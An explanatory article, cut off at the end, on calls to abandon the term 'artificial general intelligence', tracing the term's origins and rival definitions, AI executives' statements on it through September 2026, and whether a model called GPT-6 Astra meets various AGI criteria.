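# Calls to abandon the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI)

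## What does "AGI" mean, and what would it be to abandon the term?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one job, such as playing chess. Several large companies have said they intend to build AGI. The prospect has attracted vast investment, and much of the argument about the dangers of AI concerns what would happen if the companies succeeded.

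Since 2024 a growing number of people, including some heads of those same companies, have argued that the term does more harm than good. Their case became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to, as George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Musser noted that AI met some of the older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks faculties that others treat as essential.

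### From a nanotechnology conference to a company charter

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular manufacturing. Most of the paper concerns arms races between states whose factories can copy themselves, but Gubrud thought that AI could create much the same danger even if the nanotechnology never worked. He used the term for AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do this work.

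The phrase seems not to have spread at the time. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title would cause trouble, since narrow AI is real too, and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and would later co-found the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI", but that term implied that existing systems were weak, including one that had beaten the world chess champion, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines can have minds. Goertzel learned only some years later that Gubrud had used "artificial general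 intelligence" first.

Goertzel also saw problems with the new name. He conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will handle some kinds of problem better than others. The word "intelligence" was a bigger problem, because Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy definitions of it. The complaint that the term is ill-defined is therefore about as old as its circulation, and Goertzel, who put it into circulation, was one of the first to make it.

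In the 1990s, Goertzel told Musser, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was considered a nutcase. He gave a fuller account to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. In 2006 he and a colleague, Bruce Klein, held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, which Klein largely paid for himself. They discovered that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even AGI projects, that they kept quiet about to protect their reputations. An annual conference followed from 2008, which Goertzel deliberately kept neutral between methods. Earlier talk of "human-level AI" had tended to tie the goal to somebody's favourite technique, and he wanted a name for the goal that didn't commit anyone to a particular method.

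He also told Muehlhauser that a main aim of this community-building was to make it easier to attract funds and collaborators for his own projects. The name was therefore partly a fundraising device from the start, although the sums were tiny by present standards.

Industry took up the term in earnest through DeepMind, which Legg founded in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and then through OpenAI, whose Charter of April 2018 centred the company's whole mission on AGI. The Charter also promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In 2019, when OpenAI set up a new legal structure, in particular to raise more capital, Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission* repeated the Charter's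 definition of AGI almost word for word. OpenAI's *Our principles* still gave AGI as the company's mission in August 2026.

### Four definitions

The Charter defines AGI in terms of the labour market, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" excludes even a very good tool if a person has to steer it. "Most" allows for people still being better at a large share of the work. "Economically valuable" excludes anything nobody pays for. It also makes the standard change over time, because the price of work falls when machines can do it cheaply.

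Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. In a conversation that Hassabis and Manyika (2026) published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he defined AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has", on the grounds that the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible at all. He means "all" quite literally. One test he proposes is to train a system on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he added the creation of new genres of art and the bodily skill of elite athletes. Kantrowitz objected that a system like that would count as superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans across essentially all cognitive tasks. Hassabis disagreed: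 individual people have come up with new theories of physics, and he would keep the stronger word for things no human brain can do, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions. That's a fair reply about each feat taken singly. But no one person has had Einstein's physics and Mozart's music and an Olympic medal, so the standard is really the human species, and every individual human fails it. (Whether people are "general" in any strict sense is a dispute of its own.)

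François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring "skill-acquisition efficiency", which is how much new skill a system gains over some range of tasks for a given amount of experience and prior knowledge, with more credit for tasks unlike those it has met. By this measure, a child who plays a board game passably after ten minutes does better than a program that becomes unbeatable at it after millions of practice games. AGI would then be a system that picks up unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do.

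Legg and Hutter, in a 2007 paper, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave a formula for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every reward-giving environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight, and simple environments dominate the sum. Part of the formula's appeal is that it doesn't refer to humans. But no general procedure can compute K, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. The definition is precise but not *operational*, meaning that it doesn't supply a test or observation that settles whether something qualifies.

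Chollet, Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as something measured on a scale. To define AGI this way, someone has to choose which point on the scale counts as human-level.

People who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it is AGI if they use different definitions. For example, a system might train on an enormous archive of office records and then do most paid desk work better than the staff, but learn nothing more after training and never have an original idea. Under the Charter's definition, it would be a strong candidate for AGI, provided desk work makes up enough of the economy. It would fail Hassabis's standard outright. Chollet would ask how much training each skill required, and the enormous amount would count against the system. Legg and Hutter's formula would give it a score, but the score would not settle whether it was AGI.

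There are many other definitions, some based on money or growth rather than abilities. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists some of these, including $100 billion in profits and growth of 10% a year in world output. A related idea is *transformative AI*, which is defined as AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

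### Generality, level and the shape of ability

Part of the confusion comes from conflating generality, which is how many kinds of thing a system can do, with level, which is how well it does them. Musser's example is a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) could attempt almost any request but could barely write coherently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models, which is defensible as a claim about generality alone. It sounds absurd to many people because, as he told Musser, they now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence or consciousness. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers tried to separate generality from level by defining five levels for general systems. According to METR's summary, these range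 from "Emerging", on a par with unskilled people, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person, with ChatGPT at the lowest level.

Even two numbers are too few to describe an AI system's ability, because ability varies from task to task. A system has an *uneven capability profile* if it is superhuman at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy. Hassabis and Manyika give the example that models that solved very hard Olympiad problems could still get elementary sums wrong if someone rephrased the question, which would not happen to a human mathematician. A separate score for each ability describes such a system better than a single score. Abilities also improve at different speeds, so they reach human level at different times, perhaps over many years, and it is not obvious which of these times should count as the arrival of AGI.

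That may not matter for many arguments about risk, since they depend on specific capability thresholds. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which, on somebody's account, risks, duties or safeguards change. One candidate is the point at which a model can give real expert help to a person building a biological weapon, and a system could reach it while remaining poor at many other tasks. METR, in setting out dangers of this sort, notes that systems short of AGI could pose them too, to a lesser degree. AGI can itself serve as a threshold, as it does in the Charter, where a suitable rival's getting close to AGI is what would oblige OpenAI to give up the race and help.

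The traditional reason for singling out the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", is that reaching it would bring a *discontinuity*, a jump in AI's capabilities or effects much larger than the earlier trend would predict. Gubrud argued in 1997 that a machine that reasons as well as a person would also work without rest and have direct access to calculators and databases. Its owners could manufacture as many copies as they had the capacity to make, without twenty years of schooling for each one. He concluded that a machine that equaled human intelligence would probably surpass it.

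He had a second reason, which he took from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Once AI systems can do engineering as well as people, they can work on their own improvement. This is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve their successors, which can then make further improvements. This argument is separate from the one about copying and requires less, because a system that was superb at AI research and mediocre elsewhere could start the process. METR lists the automation of AI research by systems short of AGI as one thing that might speed AGI's arrival. Gubrud expected AI to develop through odd and unforeseen forms, "bypassing human equivalence". If he was right, there may never be a specific point at which machines equal people, and the first paper known to use the term "AGI" already contained a reason to doubt that it refers to such a point.

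### Three complaints and four proposals

People who want to abandon the term mostly make one of three complaints, the most common being that it is vague. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) starts from the lack of an agreed definition. OpenAI has not kept to a single definition either. The mission statement in its *Our vision for the future of AGI* explains AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention autonomy or work.

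Others find the term loaded. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that the word both describes a thing and expresses approval of it. Whoever defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having. The Charter's definition favours paid work. A test from the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, requires a body, while DeepMind's ladder leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not think AGI can be defined without value judgements, and they don't regard these judgements as a flaw, but they object to presenting them as technical choices.

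The remaining complaint is that the term is commercially convenient, because a company that chooses its own definition can announce success when doing so would help it sell a product or raise money. Hassabis, who also has products to sell, told Kantrowitz that nobody should turn AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain".

What the critics want done about it varies more than the shared slogan suggests, and "abandon AGI" can stand for any of four proposals.

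- **Drop it as a research goal.** Laboratories would stop trying to build one system that does everything, and would work on particular problems instead. This is the only one of the four that directly changes what people build. The word could survive it perfectly well, as the name of the thing they had decided not to make.
- **Drop it as a date to forecast.** Forecasters would stop asking when AGI will arrive and ask when AI will do some named thing, such as finish a months-long software project unaided. A laboratory could accept this and go on pursuing AGI.
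- **Drop it as a label for a product.** Companies would stop announcing that their latest model is AGI, or nearly. Someone who thinks AGI is close and extremely dangerous could support this as easily as someone who thinks it is a fantasy.
- **Drop the word and keep the idea.** Goertzel did this when he gave up "real AI". Nothing changes in the technology or in anyone's plans, unless the new word quietly draws the line in a different place.

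A person can object to how the term "AGI" is used and still pursue the goal. In the interview with Kantrowitz, Hassabis rejects AGI as a marketing label, defends it as the original goal of the AI field, and puts it five to ten years away. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would drop the term and keep the ambition, but with a higher target. He had told Kantrowitz some weeks earlier that the term was under-defined, and that he wished everyone could agree that AGI had already gone by and turn to superintelligence.

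An argument for one of the proposals may not support the others. Even if AGI is too vague to forecast, it doesn't follow that nobody should try to build it, and companies' abuse of the label doesn't show that the idea behind it is empty. Even changing only the word, which seems the least disruptive option, creates a problem where someone has tied a commitment to it. OpenAI has promised to stop competing if another project comes close to AGI. If "AGI" were deleted from that promise and not replaced, nobody could tell when the promise applied.

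## Which industry leaders have rejected the term, and what did they say?

In April 2024 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, told the *New York Times* that he didn't believe in AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that he thought the biggest names in technology had a "very religious" fascination with it.

Mensch rejected the idea of AGI, but most executives who have complained about AGI since then have kept the idea and objected to the word, or to its use for a particular product.

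### Sam Altman, 2024 to early 2026

In November 2024, Altman told a symposium that OpenAI now preferred to talk about levels of progress, because asking whether a system was AGI had become "too coarse as we get closer". In December, he said that the term became less useful as AGI came nearer. Some people already used it for something close to o1, a reasoning model that was then OpenAI's flagship, and others used it for true superintelligence, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AGI is becoming a "less useful term"*. Altman put OpenAI on the second level of its own five-level scale.

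Sam Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", and that for each of OpenAI's five levels, you could find people who would call it AGI. PYMNTS reported the interview under the headline *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*, which illustrates the loose usage he described.

By mid-2025 Altman had moved from refining the question to dismissing it. At a conference held by the data company Snowflake in June, he said that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", since definitions differ between people and even the same person will often define it differently (AI Magazine, 2025). He made his best-known remark in August, when an interviewer on CNBC's *Squawk Box* asked whether GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, brought the world closer to AGI. Altman replied, "I think it's not a super useful term." According to CNBC's article *Sam Altman now says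 AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super useful term'*, also on the site Newsio, his reasons were that companies and individuals were using several definitions, and that one of them, AI that does "a significant amount of the work in the world", was hard to apply because the nature of work keeps changing.

That definition is close to the one in OpenAI's Charter, so Altman's criticism also applied to his own company's definition. He didn't suggest a replacement term, but pointed to the "continuing exponential of model capability", which he said people would rely on for more and more things.

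But Altman still used AGI as a standard. Around the launch of GPT-5, he said the model fell short of AGI as he personally understood it because it could not keep learning on its own. Windows Central headlined its article *OpenAI's Sam Altman: GPT-5 fails to meet AGI standards*. He evidently had a definition precise enough to exclude a model his company was selling.

Altman made the "whooshing" remark around the end of 2025, in a podcast interview with Alex Kantrowitz. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him as saying, "We've got it wrong with AGI, we never defined that," and that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He said it hadn't changed the world much so far. He did offer a test for superintelligence, his next target, which is whether a system can do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, at being president of the United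 States or running a major company or a very large laboratory. If "we" meant OpenAI, he was wrong that AGI was never defined, because OpenAI's Charter had defined it in 2018. Altman had also predicted in 2024 that AGI would whoosh by with surprisingly little effect on society, so he was in effect saying that his own forecast had come true.

In February 2026, Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, or had come very close. He later explained that he had meant this spiritually, not literally, and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs (Pequeño, *Jensen Huang iz Nvidije kaže da smo "postigli AGI"*, Forbes, Bosnian edition). It is hard to tell from his statements whether he thinks AGI exists, but he has disliked being asked since at least 2024.

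### Anthropic, Salesforce and Microsoft

Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About 'AGI'?* had rounded up several such remarks by early 2026. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he has "always disliked" the term, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as calling it "outdated". Marc Benioff, who runs the business-software company Salesforce, called AGI marketing "hypnosis" and said he was "extremely suspect" of anyone who hypes it.

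Gizmodo quotes only a few words from each of them and leaves out the questions they were answering, so the evidence of their views is weaker than it is for Altman's. "Outdated", for instance, could mean that AI has already gone past AGI, or that the concept was poor and researchers now have better ones.

Dario Amodei, who has written about the subject at length, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that AI might outperform humans at a wide array of important tasks in as little as a year or two. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) comments that some experts would call what he describes AGI. He has therefore given up the term but kept the idea, and he still forecasts when it will come true.

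The same round-up includes Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, though he was not really objecting to the term. He said that he did not expect anyone to achieve "AGI as defined, at least by us in our contract" any time soon, and that a company declaring AGI by itself was "benchmark hacking". The contract was Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, under which the partnership could end once OpenAI reached AGI. According to leaked documents that Gizmodo cites, the contract's test for AGI was the $100 billion in profits on METR's list.

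When Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had more or less built AGI, Nadella told the same magazine that the industry was nowhere near it, and that it wasn't up to either of them to announce it. Nadella was therefore treating AGI as a meaningful standard, one that he thinks current systems don't meet.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind similarly objects to the marketing but keeps the term. He has also warned that society isn't ready for AGI and said that the prospect keeps him up at night, according to Windows Central's article on Altman's podcast remarks.

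### AMI Labs

In July 2026 Alexandre LeBrun, chief executive of AMI Labs, told TechCrunch that he avoids the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" because neither has a useful definition. His young company works on *world models*, systems that learn how their surroundings behave and predict what will happen next, which it hopes to use in robots and factories. This account relies on a machine-written summary, Performance Golf's *AMI Labs CEO Alexandre LeBrun avoids terms like AGI and superintelligence in AI discussions* (2026), so his reason is known only in outline. He goes further than Altman, who responded to the problems with "AGI" by switching to "superintelligence".

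The company's chairman, Yann LeCun, considers the term a misnomer. Before AMI Labs existed, when he was at Meta, he told an audience in Paris that his group used the name "advanced machine intelligence". He said they disliked "AGI" because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* has the transcript.

A good definition could in principle resolve LeBrun's complaint but not LeCun's. If people aren't general, then a machine that matches them isn't either, however carefully anyone specifies the test.

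LeBrun doesn't expect a term he uses himself to fare much better. "My prediction is that 'world models' will be the next buzzword," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in Entrepreneur Loop's *The 'Maverick' Founder*.

### Jensen Huang before September 2026

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that OpenAI and many of its rivals use. In 2023 he gave a fairly modest definition of AGI. He said he expected AI to be competitive with a typical human on tests of "basic intelligence" within five years, according to Mint's *Nvidia's Huang says human-level AI has arrived. Don't get too excited*.

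Huang discussed a different standard for AGI in March 2026, on a podcast with the computer scientist Lex Fridman. Fridman suggested that AGI would be a system able to do Huang's job, which meant starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. He asked whether this was five, ten or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

Huang supported his claim by saying that an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) built with the popular OpenClaw software might create an app that billions of people used briefly. "You said a billion," he told Fridman, "and you didn't say forever." He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent" (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). But Fridman had asked about a system that could do Huang's job, which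 is running Nvidia, so Huang had met the figure in Fridman's definition while ignoring the rest of it.

The next statement came on 26 August 2026, during Nvidia's quarterly results call with stock analysts, transcribed in *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (Nvidia, 2026). Ben Reitzes of Melius Research mentioned reports that recursive self-improvement was going very well at Anthropic and OpenAI, and added that OpenAI had said it could reach AGI by the end of the year. He asked how these developments would affect demand for Nvidia's products.

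Huang answered that demand would rise further. Nvidia has about 40,000 employees, and he expected it to have 400,000 or even 4 million agents one day, all running around the clock. On self-improvement, he said "we're kind of recursive at this point", because an agent can reflect on each job it finishes and update a file of notes for next time. He called this "coarse-grained", and it is much weaker than AI designing its own successors. "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI," he said, and he called all such milestones "kind of senseless at this point".

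The phrase "for many tasks" negates most of the claim, because achieving AGI only for some tasks just means doing those tasks well.

Huang went on to say that what mattered for the industry was that AI was doing useful work, that it was generating profitable *tokens* (the small units of text in which companies measure and sell a model's output), and that more computing power would generate more of them. These are sensible things to tell investors, who were his audience. But none of them compares AI with people, so they can't replace "AGI", which was meant to make that comparison.

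### September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, recorded Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* shortly before the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. He recalled reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper, in which Turing set aside the question of whether a machine is intelligent as too ill-defined and proposed a practical test instead. The interviewer said he had been going to ask what AGI is, and that it sounded as though the matter was still unsettled. Brockman replied, "Well, there you go, yes."

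When Brockman was asked about it again at the launch briefing, his answer was much bolder, though still qualified. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He thought people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and Information Age quotes him as saying "it might be about this model." He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era," which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and many others used in their headlines.

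The qualifications got less attention.

- He left the verdict to others: "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves," he said, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) relates.
- He had once predicted a single big moment, and now said that AGI had come in bits and pieces. He thought it "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI if one wished to, according to Fortune (2026).
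- A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this exchange from The New Stack, a technology news site, and concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term.

Brockman was giving a personal opinion, and he attached no definition or test to it. Altman also fell back on the word "spiritual" seven months earlier. It would be a stretch to call Brockman's remark a formal announcement by OpenAI that it had built AGI, but people could understandably take it as one, since he is the company's president and ended a product briefing with that slogan.

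Huang wrote on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived," eleven days after he had told analysts that such milestones were senseless. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he congratulated OpenAI, which had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He also promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), which adds that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. TechSpot (2026) counted the post as Huang's second such declaration of the year.

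The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus responded within hours, writing that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The research firm Forrester quotes Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* and accepts that Huang never said what he meant by AGI. But Forrester thinks AGI has arrived in some form, and accuses Marcus of raising the standard towards superintelligence.

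### Who rejects the idea, and who only the word

| Speaker | Objection | Reason given | Preferred instead | Other statements about AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Mensch (Mistral) | April 2024: doesn't believe in AGI | The fascination with it is "very religious" | None reported | None reported |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | November 2024 to August 2025: "too coarse", "very sloppy", "not a super useful term" | Too many definitions, and work keeps changing | Five levels, later superintelligence | Around the end of 2025: it went "whooshing by". February 2026: basically built, then not literally |
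| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | By early 2026: "always disliked" it | None in Gizmodo's report | "Powerful AI" | Expects AI of that kind perhaps within a year or two |
| Daniela Amodei (Anthropic) | By early 2026: "outdated" | None in Gizmodo's report | None reported | None reported |
| Marc Benioff (Salesforce) | By early 2026: "hypnosis" | Distrusts those who hype it | None reported | None reported |
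| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | By early 2026: self-declared AGI is "benchmark hacking" | The contract's standard is far off | None reported | February 2026: the industry is nowhere near AGI |
| Yann LeCun (AMI Labs) | While at Meta: "AGI" is a misnomer | Human intelligence is specialised | "Advanced machine intelligence" | None reported |
| Alexandre LeBrun (AMI Labs) | July 2026: avoids the term | No useful definition | "World models" | None reported |
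| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | August 2026: such milestones are "kind of senseless" | AI is already useful and profitable | Useful work and profitable tokens | March 2026: "achieved". September 2026: "arrived" |
| Greg Brockman (OpenAI) | September 2026: a "gray, fuzzy thing" | The definition is unsettled | None | The same day: "I do think we're there" |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | 2026: not to be a marketing term | Companies should not use it for commercial gain | Keeps "AGI" | Five to ten years away |

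Only Mensch and LeCun reject the idea of AGI. Dario Amodei rejects only the word, and judging by his summary, LeBrun may be doing the same. Nadella and Hassabis object to premature claims of AGI, which is close to the opposite of abandoning the term, because calling a claim premature requires some notion of what would make it true. Benioff's remarks are too short to classify confidently, but he also seems to object to hype.

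Huang changed his position most clearly, reversing his opinion on whether AGI was worth announcing. His view of the facts barely changed. In March he thought AI had achieved AGI, in August that it had done so for many tasks, and in September that AGI had arrived. Altman instead treated AGI as already behind us and raised the target to superintelligence. He called the term not very useful in August 2025, and OpenAI's president welcomed everyone to the AGI era thirteen months later, but AGI remained the company's stated mission throughout.

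Gizmodo attributed the complaints to the industry backing away from a promise it could not keep, because large language models can't reach AGI. That explanation might fit Nadella. It fits Amodei poorly, since he expects AGI within a couple of years, and Altman and Huang even less, since both have said at some point that it is already here. Executives who dislike the term disagree about whether AGI has arrived, is near or is a long way off, so an executive's dislike of it is a poor guide to what he or she expects AI to do.

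In these remarks, none of the leaders called for an end to building very capable and broadly useful systems. Even LeCun, who denies that people have general intelligence, told his Paris audience that he wanted machines with a working model of the world, a lasting memory and the ability to plan.

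## Is "AGI" too vague to be useful?

Shortly before OpenAI released Astra, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast. Information Age reported that he also said in the interview that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. That claim illustrates the main complaint about the term's vagueness, because it is hard to think of any finding about OpenAI's models that would disprove it.

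Critics of the term argue that people use "AGI" for different things, so a listener who hears only "this is AGI" can't tell which claim the speaker is making. If somebody then finds a task that the system fails, the speaker can reply that he never meant that sort of task, so nobody can check the claim. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that some computer scientists avoid the term for this reason.

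Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says the problem got worse because AI's capabilities developed unevenly. Years may separate the first definition of AGI to be met from the last, so forecasts depend heavily on which definition is used. If AI had improved smoothly, say from mouse to chimp to human level, one system might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and their differences would hardly have mattered. Toner imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, equipped with tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. Critics of AGI as a research goal call this an "illusion of consensus".

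### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's published results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the decades. Neither Huang nor Brockman had said what he meant by AGI, so the society could not judge the model by their criteria, and it found no generally accepted test to use instead.

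The most informative independent evidence comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in Chollet's series of tests, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, learn how the game behaves, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

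Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own context management. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. In the second, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compresses long histories so that they fit. The choice of harness affected the score far more than the reasoning effort setting did. Across six effort settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and never below 96.7% with the second. With OpenAI's context management, Astra also beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average.

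OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure in its opening lines. ARC Prize publishes both figures and uses the lower one to compare models from different companies. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra only partly did.

ARC Prize did not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that even a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. It also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not yet sufficient, according to The Next Web.

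Here is how Astra fares under nine accounts of AGI:

| Account of AGI | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ability in language (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | So did the chatbots of 2023 |
| "Competent AGI" (Forrester) | Yes, in Forrester's judgement | It builds tools and learns within a session |
| All the cognitive capabilities of the human mind (Hassabis) | No | What it learns in a session doesn't last |
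| $100 billion in profits (OpenAI's contract with Microsoft) | No | OpenAI reportedly burned through $8 billion in cash in 2025, per Kahn |
| Any human skill, acquired as efficiently as people acquire it (ARC Prize) | Not shown | The evidence covers one kind of game |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not shown | Scores on computer work are mixed, and much paid work isn't computer work |
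| Passes for a person in conversation (Turing) | Not shown | The AGI Society cites only evidence from earlier GPT models |
| At least matches the median adult in ten mental faculties (Google DeepMind, March 2026) | Can't be applied yet | Existing tests are weakest for five of the ten, per Kahn |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | Can't be applied | It doesn't specify which humans, or smarter at what |

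Forrester's "yes" is weaker than it looks. Its definition of August 2025 requires software that pursues goals autonomously across domains, but its first stage, "competent AGI", requires only that a system work well in one domain under close supervision, so a system could reach the first stage without meeting the definition. Forrester says Astra barely qualifies on learning and tool-building, and calls collaboration "the thin leg". It also conflates two experiments. Astra did write its own software libraries for the games, but ARC Prize describes this in a third set-up, where the model could run code and had help that the human players lacked. Still, readers can dispute the verdict only because Forrester published its criteria a year in advance.

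The Charter's definition is hard to apply. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on another test, AutomationBench, but neither score measures how Astra compares with people who do such work for a living. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Todd's simpler test in *Do we already have AGI?* is whether you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. He thought AI had clearly not passed it, though he was writing about Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than Astra.

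Todd also responds to the common argument that the raw intelligence already exists and only the surrounding software is missing. He says that if nobody has built the software, nobody has AGI yet. OpenAI has built some of it for Astra, so by Todd's reasoning the 99.9% figure should count, whereas ARC Prize's remark about a future AGI supports using the 62.7% figure. People can therefore disagree about what counts as "the system" even before they define AGI. The AGI Society raises a related difficulty about the proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, which OpenAI disclosed within days of the AGI claims. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it, so the proof isn't evidence of what Astra can do by itself.

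Even the comparison with human players leaves out whatever Astra learned in training, because ARC Prize counts actions from the start of each game. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first, and would learn better than people after reading far less. Astra doesn't meet that standard, however well it plays the games.

People can cite a published definition of AGI either to claim that Astra is AGI or to deny it. Gary Marcus disputed Huang's claim using a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, at least eight of which a system should complete. Less than a year earlier, he had put his name to a different definition, by Hendrycks and others.

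### The Bay Area from Los Angeles

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, as a destination for someone travelling from Los Angeles. The destination is clear from far away but becomes ambiguous as the traveller approaches it.

In a straight line, San Francisco is about 560 kilometres from Los Angeles, and San Jose, at the southern end of the bay, is about 490 kilometres away in almost exactly the same direction. Two people who set off together from Los Angeles for "the Bay Area" can drive for hours without discovering that one of them means San Francisco and the other San Jose. By the time they get to Palo Alto, San Jose is 25 kilometres behind them and San Francisco is 45 kilometres ahead. They now disagree about whether they have reached their destination, and one wants to turn round while the other wants to keep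 going.

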